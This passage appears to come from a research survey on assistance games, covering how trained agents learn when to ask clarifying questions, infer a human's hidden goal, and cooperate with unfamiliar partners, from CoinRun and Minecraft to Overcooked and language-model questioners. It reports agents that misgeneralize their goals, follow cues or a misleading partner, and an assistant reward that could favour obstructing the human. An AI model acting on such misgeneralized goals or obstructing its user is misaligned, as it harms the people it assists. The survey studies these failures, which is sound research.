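The researchers first trained a model to imitate an ideal questioner. It stopped after the right number of questions in 98 percent of episodes and earned an average reward of 0.938. They trained it further with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. In one of five runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it named an item after one question in 84 percent of the cases that needed more, but its average reward was still 0.881.

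The reward did not favour this habit. With two candidates left, a guess is worth 0 on average and another question is worth 0.9. But GRPO gives every step of a conversation the same credit, so it is bad at identifying the question that raised the reward, and few conversations needed a second question. The model started with the right behaviour, and training on a correct reward replaced it with something close to "ask once, then answer".

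Khebour and Krishnaswamy's method avoids the problem by computing the belief outside the trained network. An ordinary program works out which candidates remain and passes the list to a small trained network, which chooses between asking and answering. In over 99 percent of its decisions, the network asks if more than one candidate remains and answers otherwise. This is the ideal rule when the penalty for asking is 0.1, but it would be the wrong rule at a penalty of 1.2, which the researchers did not test.

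### How people do on the same tests

People are a useful comparison because they clearly do sometimes ask out of uncertainty. In one experiment in *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) varied the prior over what another person wanted. The 125 participants imagined situations such as tending a bar where a customer asks what drinks there are. Customers were either equally likely to want cocktails or soft drinks, or nearly all wanted one kind. When the menu was long, participants asked what the customer wanted more often if both kinds were equally likely. When it was short, the prior made no clear difference, presumably because reading out the whole menu was easy.

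In another experiment, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. On a 100-point scale, participants rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask when there were two or three cabinets than when there was one. Going from two to three made no difference, but people could respond to uncertainty and still show this pattern. The belief-tracker wouldn't change its behaviour if there were a third Sam either. Its chance of guessing correctly would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, but asking is already the better choice at 1/2. A test therefore has to vary the uncertainty enough to change the best action. When mistakes were more serious, the ratings for asking rose by about 4.5 points, a much smaller effect than that of uncertainty.

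### Why one test is not enough

An assistant with the rule "ask if the address book shows two matching names" passes the first two tests in the table without any belief about what the person wants. It fails the test where hints have already made clear which Sam the person means. With the added clause "unless a question costs more than 1", it also passes the price test. Each test excludes only rules that behave differently from an uncertain assistant in that test, and someone who knows the tests can always write a longer rule that passes all of them. Training can also produce such a rule if developers use the tests as training data.

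A stronger test checks how the factors trade off against each other. The belief-tracker should stop asking when the penalty for asking exceeds 2(1 − p), which is 1.0 when the two Sams are equally likely, 0.6 when p is 0.7, and 0.4 when p is 0.8. A tester can find the penalty at which an assistant stops asking for several strengths of evidence and see whether the results fall on this line. The tester can also produce the same p with a hint, a changed prior, or different wording, and the switching point should not change. A belief-tracker needs only p to get all of this right, whereas a collection of cues needs a separate entry for nearly every combination, so cues become an increasingly unlikely explanation as the number of combinations grows.

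You and colleagues tried something similar after fine-tuning three of their models on a range of prices and expert accuracies. By the usual standard, fine-tuning worked well, reducing the points lost through bad decisions by 59 to 87 percent on new questions. The researchers then compared conditions in which consulting the expert had the same expected score for different reasons, such as a better expert at a higher price. The models should have treated these conditions alike, but on the researchers' measure, inconsistency rose from 0.05–0.10 before fine-tuning to 0.11–0.31 afterwards.

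Some of that rise in inconsistency may be a side effect of the models learning to use prices and accuracies, because a model that ignored both would be perfectly consistent. Two control models fit this explanation, with inconsistency below 0.01 and hardly any sign of a threshold in their choices. Even so, the fine-tuned models had evidently not learned to combine accuracy and price into a single expected score, although doing so would have earned them the full reward.

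The question itself provides another check. An assistant that is unsure which Sam to choose should ask something that distinguishes between the Sams, and should act on the reply. In Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, models had to identify one of three coloured grids from a person's description and could ask for clarification. GPT-5-mini asked on 6 percent of the easiest items and 17 percent of the harder ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about equally often at every level of difficulty, and only 42 percent of its questions were relevant to the task. After a person answered its questions, its accuracy on those items fell from 78 percent to 74.

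*CLEAT* (2026) turns this check into a training method. It continues the same conversation with and without a given question, compares the returns, and trains the agent on the difference. That difference measures the question's value to that particular agent, which may be zero if the agent can't use the reply.

### Confident about the wrong goal

Instead of running these tests, designers could write the rule by hand and have the agent ask whenever its measured confidence is low. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using the CoinRun agent that runs to the right instead of fetching the coin. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked, the mentor chose its next move.

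The researchers used five measures of the agent's confidence in its next move, such as the probability of its most likely action, to decide when it asked for help, and tested each on 1,000 levels. At every rate of asking, all five gave a higher average score than no help, with no significant difference among them. But asking equally often at random moments scored significantly higher than any of the five.

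The agent asked most often when it had reached the far wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it passed the coin. By the time it asked, it had already gone wrong. It was confident about how to keep running right, and in the middle of a level it had no reason to doubt that. Similarly, an office assistant that takes "Sam" to mean Sam in accounts may be sure which address to click, even if the user meant someone else. In an assistance game, uncertainty about θ is what matters, and uncertainty about the next action is a poor substitute for it when the agent has the wrong goal.

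A detector for unusual observations did better than the confidence measures, but only about as well as random asking. To see how much room for improvement remained, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks directly on the levels with displaced coins, rewarding them for choosing well between the agent's move and the mentor's. Both did far better than random asking, and better than the mentor playing alone, but they learned to ask in different situations. The network that took the screen as input asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal features as input, and asked 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

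That second network is a clear case of cue-driven deference produced by training on a correct reward. It probably could only have learned to rely on cues, because the first agent's features seem not to have represented the coin at all. The first agent could always reach the coin by running to the right, so it could succeed in training without detecting it.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 19 environments, including other video games and simulated robot arms, and penalized getting help. It compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated rules in several. When networks were trained on the test conditions, they did better in 15 of the 19 environments if they received the raw observations as well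 as the first agent's internal features. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to work alone learns little usable information about its own uncertainty.

Training in an assistance game encourages the network to acquire that information, because questions asked at the right moment earn reward. These results are therefore stronger evidence against adding a confidence rule to a finished agent than against training an agent to ask from the start.

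## What have assistants trained on assistance games learned?

Only a few groups have trained neural networks to help a partner whose goal is hidden, and most of their games are tiny. In the tiny games, networks learned from shared reward alone to infer the goal and, in one case, to ask about it. In a much larger building game, the assistant learned almost nothing from reward alone, and it became useful only when researchers also trained it to predict the goal and plan with the predictions.

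### Asking without words

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two networks together, a "principal" and an assistant, on a five-by-five board with ten objects of two kinds. Only the principal was given the kind to collect. A player collected an object by stepping on it, and both players received +1 for the right kind and −1 for the wrong one. The players could not send messages, so the assistant had to learn the goal from the principal's movements.

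On new layouts the pair averaged 4.6 points. A principal trained to play alone averaged 4.0, and a pair whose assistant also saw the target averaged 4.9. An assistant without memory collected nothing. When each of the principal's moves carried a penalty of 0.4, the assistant took over nearly all the collecting, and sometimes inferred the target from the principal staying still. When each player could see only the neighbouring squares, the assistant followed the principal until it made an informative move, then went off to collect on its own.

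In the most striking version, the assistant learned to ask the principal a question by moving. The board was a small L with one object on it, and the assistant saw the target in half the episodes. In the other half, it moved into the principal's view, and the principal then stepped towards the object only if it was worth collecting. Nobody had programmed this exchange or rewarded it separately.

This is still weak evidence that the assistant defers because it is uncertain. Its input showed directly whether it had been given the target, so an assistant that had only learned to approach the principal when the target was missing would earn as much reward as one that weighed its beliefs about the target. There were only eight possible tasks, so Woodward and colleagues had to test the networks on the same eight used in training. They could have separated the two explanations by raising the penalty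 on the principal's moves until an answer was no longer worth having, but did not.

Ten people each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without, in a version where the networks received the board as an image. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, compared with 4.6 for the assistant and its training partner. In 12 percent of the assisted games, the assistant collected the wrong kind of object throughout. Excluding those games, the average with the assistant was 4.7, so wrong inferences about the goal explain the whole gap between the participants and the training partner.

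An assistant that efficiently gathers plums for someone who wants lemons may not have misgeneralized its goal, since a perfect Bayesian that expected people to move like its training partner could make the same mistake. Woodward and colleagues attribute the mistake to conventions that the two networks had developed together. In the version with restricted sight, for example, the two players tended to open with a move in the same direction every time, and that direction differed between training runs.

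### Learning when to stand back

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models people who are still learning what they like. A simulated human has 50 turns with four levers, and each lever gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability. On each turn, the human suggests a lever, and the assistant pulls that lever or a different one. Only the human sees the reward.

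The assistant was a recurrent network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. One simulated human stayed with a lever after a win and switched after a loss. The assistant and this human fell short of always pulling the best lever by 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy based on seeing every payout. The network had evidently learned to infer wins and losses from the human's next suggestion.

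In a variant, the assistant either pulled a lever itself or let the human pull one, and it could learn about the human's tastes only by letting the human act. The trained network first tried the levers evenly so that the human could sample them, then let the human pull levers and observed the choices, and finally pulled the lever that the human seemed to prefer. If the simulated human knew the payouts from the start, the network skipped the first step.

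The network deferred less as evidence came in, as the theory prescribes. However, every game lasted 50 turns, so it could have used the turn number alone to learn roughly when to stop watching. It had to infer which lever the human preferred, but it didn't have to use its remaining uncertainty to decide when to take over. Games with humans who made up their minds unusually early or late would show whether it used that uncertainty.

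In *Post Mortem-ing My Earliest ML Research Paper 7 Years Later*, Chan explains that the recurrent network was used to track beliefs implicitly. An explicit belief would have been a probability distribution over the human's own beliefs about the levers, which the planning software of the time handled badly. Chan ran such software for hours on some of the environments and confirmed that the networks' policies there were optimal. This agrees with the bandit results of Mikulik and colleagues, though Chan's networks had to learn about the payouts through a simulated human.

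### A house that only the human can see

The Minecraft assistance game that Laidlaw and colleagues built has more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal is a house from a collection that people had designed in Minecraft, and the researchers kept some houses out of training for the tests. At each step the assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. It cannot ask questions, so it can defer only by waiting or by undoing work that the human has rejected.

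The researchers first trained assistants with PPO, alongside a simulated human that imitated recorded players. The table shows how the assistants did over 1,000 games with new houses. The PPO changes are cumulative.

| Assistant | House completed by the pair (%) | Blocks placed or broken by the human | House built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simulated human alone) | 70.8 | 200 | – |
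| PPO with memory | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO without memory | 72.4 | 200 | 2.2 |
| … rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0 | 200 | 3.5 |
| … with extra training on block types | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| AssistanceZero, search off during the test | 80.2 | 158 | 27.3 |

PPO easily learned to build a house that it could see, so the difficulty came from the goal being hidden. A wrong block loses as much reward as a correct one gains, so placing or breaking blocks has a negative expected reward when the assistant is right less than half the time. An untrained network is nearly always wrong, so early in training the assistant mainly learned to stop touching blocks, which left it little chance to discover that correct actions are rewarded. The reward was also very noisy because it included points from the human's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly,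 and because even sensible guesses sometimes lost points.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by counting only the assistant's own blocks in its reward. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous. Under the shared reward, a correct block is worth the same whoever places it. If only the assistant's blocks count, each correct block the human places is one the assistant can no longer be rewarded for, so the assistant may gain by getting in the human's way.

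The results suggest that the assistant was idle because optimization failed, not because it had learned a proxy for the goal. Goal misgeneralization requires a policy that does well in training, and this one did badly even though far better policies were available. PPO also worked in Chan and colleagues' small game, so it can solve assistance games when the reward is easier to learn from.

The idle assistant is also an extreme case of frequent deference that is unrelated to θ. It waits whether or not the rest of the house is obvious.

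### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do about it. A recurrent network reads the history h of the game so far and produces four outputs:

- the policy π(a^R | h), a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- the value V(h), the total discounted reward it expects from here on;
- the goal prediction p(θ | h), a probability for each block type at each location;
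- the human-action prediction p(a^H | h), a probability for each thing the human might do next.

A tree search then uses these outputs to choose an action. It runs 100 short simulations per decision in training, as follows:

1. Starting from the present history, choose the assistant action with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the action's average result in the simulations so far, N(h) is the number of simulated choices made at this point, and N(h, a) is the number that picked this action. The second part favours actions that the policy recommends and the search has seldom tried, with c setting how strongly.
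2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Add both actions to the history to get h′, and estimate the reward by averaging over the possible goals: Σ_θ p(θ | h′) · R(s, a^H, a^R; θ).
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that is new to the search, and run the network on it to get a value.
5. Pass the rewards and that value back along the path to update each Q.

The assistant then mostly takes the actions that the search tried most often. In step 3, the network predicts the goal again after an imagined human move, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by watching, which gives waiting a value even though no one rewards it.

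After a batch of games, gradient descent reduces the following loss, averaged over time steps. KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and each λ sets the weight of its term.

L = λ₁ · KL(search choices ‖ π) + λ₂ · (V − actual return)² − λ₃ · log p(θ | h) + λ₄ · KL(goal prediction now ‖ goal prediction then) − λ₅ · log p(a^H | h)

The λ₁ term trains the policy to immediately make the choice that the search reached after 100 simulations. The λ₂ term corrects the value estimate. The λ₃ term penalizes the network for giving a low probability to the true house, and the λ₅ term penalizes it for giving a low probability to what the human did. Because the training program has access to θ, the λ₃ term trains the network to predict the goal at every step, even if the assistant hasn't touched a block, which avoids the problem that PPO had.

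The λ₄ term is there because Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal output tended to overfit to the most recently seen houses. A game could last 1,500 steps and training used 64 at a time, so a single house could appear in more than 20 rounds of training. Memorizing the current houses would then lower the loss without using the human's behaviour. The λ₄ term keeps the network's prediction for each step close to the one it made when it first played that step, before training on that part of the game. Without the term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25 to 18 percent in a smaller comparison, although the margins of error were about 5 points on each figure.

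Goal prediction was not enough without the search. When the researchers added the same kind of prediction loss to PPO, it never raised the assistant's share by more than 0.6 percentage points in five like-for-like comparisons, and it cut the best variant's share from 7.2 to 2.8 percent. A network can apparently learn something about the goal without learning from a noisy reward how to act on it. Similarly, Kuo and colleagues' reward-only agent pulled the informative lever but then failed to use the information it gave.

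### With real players

For the human study, Laidlaw and colleagues retrained the assistant with a simulated human that combined imitation with planning. Sixteen participants each built one house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced Minecraft player. The participants didn't know which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

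The gap between the two trained assistants partly reflects how much training each had. The imitation-trained one first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions from 10,000 games, but its examples of a person assisting came from only nine games. AssistanceZero could practise with the simulated human for as long as the researchers chose to run it. The study shows that AssistanceZero was useful to real people, but it doesn't rule out that imitation could produce an equally good assistant.

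Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest of them. The researchers had not programmed or separately rewarded this response.

### Inference or habit?

Several of these results indicate that the assistant inferred θ. The test houses were new, so it could not have succeeded by recalling finished buildings. Removing its memory cut its share of the house from about 25 percent to roughly zero, even though it could still see the current blocks and who last changed each one. It also broke several blocks after the human had broken one, which makes sense if it had revised its estimate of the wall's height.

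The assistant's explicit goal prediction does not establish that its policy relies on that prediction. The assistant played just as well with the search turned off, when nothing required the policy output to depend on the goal output. The two outputs share most of a network, so the policy may depend on the same information as the goal prediction, or it may have learned to reproduce the search's choices as a large set of habits.

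The goal output can also express only limited beliefs, because it gives a separate probability for each location. These probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward for placing one block, since the score adds up block by block, but they cannot express a belief such as "the walls are either all three blocks high or all four". The response to corrections suggests that the network represents such connections between locations somewhere else.

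The assistant could be making these corrections by following a simpler rule, which is to break similar blocks nearby whenever the human breaks a block that the assistant placed. This rule would nearly always work with a simulated human that breaks blocks mainly because they are wrong. A test could have a person break a block by accident, or to replace it with a different material. An assistant that infers the goal should use the rest of the evidence to decide whether the neighbouring blocks are wrong too, while one that follows the rule would break them. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't run a test like this, vary the penalty for a mistake, or compare different histories that support the same conclusion about the house.

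Their game would also need to change before it could test caution, because mistakes in it are easy to repair. Suppose the assistant gives probability p to a block belonging in an empty spot, and the human's next move will show whether it does. Placing a wrong block loses 1 point, but breaking it a step later earns the point back. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, placing the block at once is worth p − 0.05(1 − p), and waiting is worth 0.95p, so placing it at once is better whenever p is above one half. If the block could not be removed, placing it would be worth 2p − 1, and the assistant should wait unless p was above about 0.95. AssistanceZero's habit of guessing and then repairing is therefore close to optimal under its reward, and the game gave it little reason to learn the restraint that the off-switch game is about.

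### A guarantee that needs no belief

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* approaches the problem from theory, with algorithms for small, finite games in place of neural networks. The players repeat the one-round game T times, θ can change between rounds, and the shared reward lies between 0 and 1. The paper measures success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight) − (total reward earned)

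The paper's algorithms for the two players achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, with regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the best pair of policies would average 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches 0.57. When the players share a code in advance that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, regret grows roughly as √T, which is essentially the best possible rate. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger α unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

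The assistant in this scheme does not need a belief about θ. For the T^(3/4) result, it can use any learning algorithm that tracks a changing best choice well enough. It treats each human action as a signal and learns by trial which response brings the most reward, while the human's algorithm does the joint planning. An assistant that only reacts to cues can therefore be proven to perform well. The proof relies on the assistant seeing its reward after every round, so a cue that stops working soon lowers the reward it sees. After deployment, an assistant like AssistanceZero does not see its reward and could keep following a stale cue.

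### Language models

One reason so few people have trained assistants this way, according to Chan's retrospective, is that the framework was too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how it could be done, with chat messages as the actions and written task descriptions as θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge from the description whether the task was complete. An assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would still rate the task as unfinished.

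Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shop assistant, which stopped asking second questions in one run, comes close to this on a small scale. Other assistants from 2026 keep the hidden goal but change the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains a language model to maximize a simulated user's ratings. A user can be pleased with a bad answer, so this reward brings back a problem that assistance games were meant to avoid.

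In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model that asks a simulated customer questions while another model handles the customer's request. The reward for a question is how much its answer raises the log probability that the model gives to the customer's true goal, and asking nothing earns 0.

If the simulated customer reveals the goal in reply to any vague question, the model can earn this reward without learning to ask about what is missing. A developer who looked only at the reward might then mistake a stock question for a real effort to resolve doubt. Deng and colleagues therefore used a stricter customer, who gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

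The questioner was trained only on shop requests, then tested on airline requests too. Without any questioner, the request-handling model succeeded on 16.5 percent of shop tasks and 14.3 percent of airline tasks. Adding the trained questioner raised these rates to 18.3 and 17.3 percent. A questioner rewarded according to another model's ratings of its questions also reached 18.3 percent on shop tasks, but success on airline tasks fell to 8.0 percent. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the difference between the two questioners there is four or five tasks. The ratings-based reward was also flawed, so this isn't goal misgeneralization as defined earlier. Still, the two questioners' equal scores on shop tasks did not show which one would lower success on airline tasks.

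Rewarding an assistant for gaining information also rewards it for learning details that make no difference to the task, a criticism Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make of information gain in general. Their assistant REVOIR uses a belief written into the program and needs no training. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

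*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a training scheme that should reduce the reward for cue-following. The scheme starts from a complete specification, withholds varying parts of it from the assistant, and varies how much interaction the assistant may have. An assistant allowed little interaction has to work out which missing detail matters most, so a fixed routine of questions should get less reward.

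*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) suggests that ordinary training with simulated users doesn't teach an agent to recognize what it still needs to find out from the user. Its agent uses software tools on a user's behalf, in conversations where something the user said never reached it. After training, the agent already asked for most of the missing identifiers. Getting it to ask more questions recovered little of what was lost, because it often acted without recognizing which of the user's requirements was still unresolved.

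## What happens when the human differs from the one used in training?

An assistant trained with a simulated human learns how that simulation pursues each goal, so it may misread the goals of a real person who pursues them differently. Developers can hardly avoid using simulations, because training takes far more practice than people can provide. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained game-playing agents for a billion steps each. The people in their study played 300 steps a minute, so one person would have to play non-stop for more than six years to partner a single agent through its training.

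Recordings of people at work are cheaper, but they show only how people reacted to the helper they had at the time. A new assistant does new things, and training has to include people's reactions to them. Someone therefore has to supply a rule that simulates human behaviour in unrecorded situations, and the assistant learns to interpret human behaviour as if people followed that rule, including its oddities.

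### Wrong human model or poor generalization?

In the first section's example, the assistant expected a sideways block with probability 0.8 from a builder who wants a wall and 0.3 from one who wants a tower, so two such blocks made it 88 percent sure of a wall. Suppose that real customers lay a broad base before they build a tower, so that the true probabilities of a sideways block are 0.4 for a wall and 0.6 for a tower. After the same two blocks, the chance that the customer wants a wall is only 31 percent. The assistant has reasoned correctly from a wrong model of the human. Its policy is already the best one for the training setting, so more training there would not correct the error.

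Now suppose that 0.8 and 0.3 are right for real people, but that nearly all the simulated builders start in the left corner of the plot. A Bayesian would draw the same conclusions about a customer who starts on the right. A network might have learned to respond only to blocks near the left corner, because that earned almost full reward. The human model is adequate here, but the policy generalizes badly from it.

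Only the second assistant has clearly misgeneralized, because the first behaves correctly for the setting it was trained in. To tell whether a failure comes from misgeneralization or from the human model, a researcher could pair real people with the best possible policy for the simulation. If that policy also fails, the human model is the cause. Researchers can't compute that policy for most games, but one early experiment came close.

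### Strangers in a kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the cooperative cooking video game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish, which earns a shared reward of 20. Both players know what earns reward, so there is no hidden θ, and the game tests only whether an agent can work with a stranger's habits.

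Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens, then split the recordings in half. They trained an imitation model on one half to serve as a practice partner, and a second model on the other half to stand in for an unfamiliar human. They then trained some agents with copies of themselves, some in a small population of agents, and some with the practice partner.

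The agents that had trained only with other agents scored very well together. With the stand-in human they struggled to do even as well as the imitation model did. The agents that had trained with the practice partner did much better. Some of the habits behind the failures were easy to see:

- In a kitchen with two pots, self-trained agents used only the top one. When the human filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for her to deliver soup from the top.
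- In a ring-shaped kitchen, they generally behaved as if traffic ran in one direction for a given part of the job, and kept colliding with the human until she gave way.
- In a cramped kitchen, they insisted on one route to the serving counter even when a human was standing in it.

These habits did no harm in training because the partner shared them. Such assumptions are riskier in cooperation than in competition. In a small competitive example from the paper, an agent plans for a reward of 3 but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent aims for a reward of 8, expecting its partner to act sensibly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1.

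Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Overall, the agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher than both other types. They led in three kitchens and were about level with the best rival in the other two, where the imitation model matched human play poorly. The researchers had excluded 41 games because the recording was broken or the participant seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. When they included the uncooperative games, the lead over self-trained agents narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

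The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' quirks during the game and worked around them, for example by keeping out of the way. Real users may therefore partly hide an assistant's faults by adapting to them.

Carroll and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to separating the effects of a wrong human model from those of a policy that generalizes badly. They used a planner, a program that calculates near-optimal moves for a given model of its partner. The planner did well when it had an exact model of the stand-in human. When it was given the practice partner as its model instead, it and the stand-in often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. Both always took their single most likely or best move, so nothing broke the loop. The planner had no learned policy that could generalize badly, so a wrong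 human model was enough to cause the failure, even though that model and the stand-in both came from recordings of people playing the same game.

An agent can also fail to learn because the human model it trains with is too helpful. In most of the kitchens, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start let it earn the reward alone and never learned to play well. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by having the agents train with copies of themselves first.

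### More partners, or more realistic ones?

Strouse and colleagues tried to prepare agents to work with people without using any human data. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 agents, each with a copy of itself, and saved every one before training, about halfway through, and at the end. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96 saved versions. The saved versions never changed, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

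The new agent and a model standing in for a human player delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game. An agent trained only with the 32 fully trained partners averaged 4.7 with the same model. The difference was larger with partners that moved at random, 8.6 soups against 1.0.

Variety in skill mattered more than the number of partners. With only four original agents, saved at the same three points, the average was 8.4, so a dozen partners of mixed ability prepared the new agent better than 32 experts did. Results levelled off at about 32 original agents, and 128 gave 10.8.

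In the human study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. They delivered significantly more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any other type, including one trained with an imitation model of people. They also preferred it, though only narrowly over the imitation-trained agent (p = 0.047). One reason may be that people spent much of the game standing still. Fully trained agents rarely stand still, so an agent that practises only with them never learns to play with a partner who does.

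Carroll and colleagues considered whether their human model helped only because its erratic behavior exposed the agent to more situations, but thought this unlikely. Strouse and colleagues' results make this explanation more plausible, because partners that imitated nobody prepared the agent better than a model of people did. That model was learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen, however, so a better one might have prepared the agent equally well.

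*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25.

All of Strouse and colleagues' training partners had the same goal, though, and the researchers point out that their agents do not learn to infer what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how such agents can fail, using a version of the game in which a human who dislikes onions picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play still added onions to the human's soup, which made the order worthless. The paper's remedy is to include training partners with varied preferences, even ones that score badly under the game's own reward.

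In an assistance game, the human's goal θ and skill therefore need to vary independently during training. The assistant needs to meet both clumsy and skilled people who want a wall, and both clumsy and skilled people who want a tower. If all the clumsy builders in training wanted towers, clumsiness itself would become evidence of wanting a tower.

### A partner that was always right

The agent that followed a misleading partner around a course of coloured spheres is probably the clearest case of misgeneralization about another player. Shah and colleagues took it from another team's study of "cultural transmission", meaning learning by watching others, rather than designing an agent to fail.

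The correct order for visiting the spheres was random in each episode. The agent gained reward for reaching the correct next sphere and lost reward for reaching a wrong one, and it received its past rewards as an input. In some episodes, an expert partner demonstrated the order and then disappeared at a random moment. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the order, and continue alone. It was never rewarded directly for following, although it was also trained to predict the partner's position.

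In the test, the partner stayed for the whole episode and visited the spheres in the worst possible order, and the agent kept following it. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 on this task. The trained agent's score was substantially negative, so its skill made the outcome worse.

The agent had enough information to notice the problem. Suppose a Bayesian agent starts with a 1 percent suspicion that its partner is unreliable, and that it enters a wrong sphere 1 percent of the time when following a reliable partner and every time when following an unreliable one. One penalty for a wrong sphere raises its suspicion to 50 percent, and a second raises it to 99 percent. Shah and colleagues describe much the same intended behaviour, in which the agent follows its partner at first, notices the penalty, and then explores.

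Both faults may have contributed. Every partner in training was an expert, so the agent had no grounds for even a 1 percent suspicion that a partner might be bad, and a Bayesian agent certain of its partner's expertise would attribute every penalty to its own mistakes. But the agent had also received penalties in training, and some episodes had no partner, which gave it a chance to learn what penalties meant. A policy that generalized well might have used that knowledge when paired with a bad partner. We cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether it relied on a false belief about partners or had no belief about them at all.

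The team that built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn whom to follow. Shah and colleagues tested the same kind of remedy on CoinRun. When they placed the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, instead of always at the end, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were. If varying the partners works the same way, a few unreliable ones might be enough, but a developer has to think of including them.

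### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of simulating the human in their Minecraft game. Two learned purely from reward, one by PPO and one by AlphaZero. Three imitated people, using 18 recorded games by five players. The player built alone in half of the games and had an experienced player's help in the rest. The last three used a method called piKL, which runs a tree search for moves that earn reward but favours those to which the imitation model assigns high probability.

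The table shows how well each builder predicted real players' actions and how fast it built a house alone. Prediction error is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the action the player took, so lower is better.

| Simulated builder | Error, player alone | Error, player with helper | House finished after 3 min (%) | After 10 min (%) | After 20 min (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
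| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79 | 99 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Imitation, games alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8 | 30 | 58 |
| Imitation, games with helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10 | 40 | 71 |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9 | 41 | 71 |
| piKL, games alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25 | 66 | 82 |
| piKL, games with helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26 | 74 | 92 |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26 | 75 | 91 |
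| Real players | – | – | 25 | 80 | 95 |

With natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15 percent for the player's actual move, which is quite good in a game with more than 20,000 possible actions. The PPO builder's error of 12.23 corresponds to about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than spreading the probability evenly over every action, so optimal play is evidently a very poor guide to how people build.

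The imitation models predicted single moves best but built much too slowly. Their small errors add up over a long game and lead them into situations that the recorded players never reached. Adding a search corrected most of this with little loss of accuracy. But when Laidlaw and colleagues gave reward more influence over the search, the piKL builder finished 39 percent of the house in three minutes, compared with 25 percent for real players, and its predictions got worse.

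They then trained an assistant with each builder and tested it for 100 games with every other one. The assistants trained with piKL builders did best, measured by how much of the house the pair finished and how much work the assistant saved the builder. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero builders did worst, probably because a near-perfect builder never misplaces a block. An assistant used to such a builder would treat a real player's slip as strong evidence that the player is building a different house.

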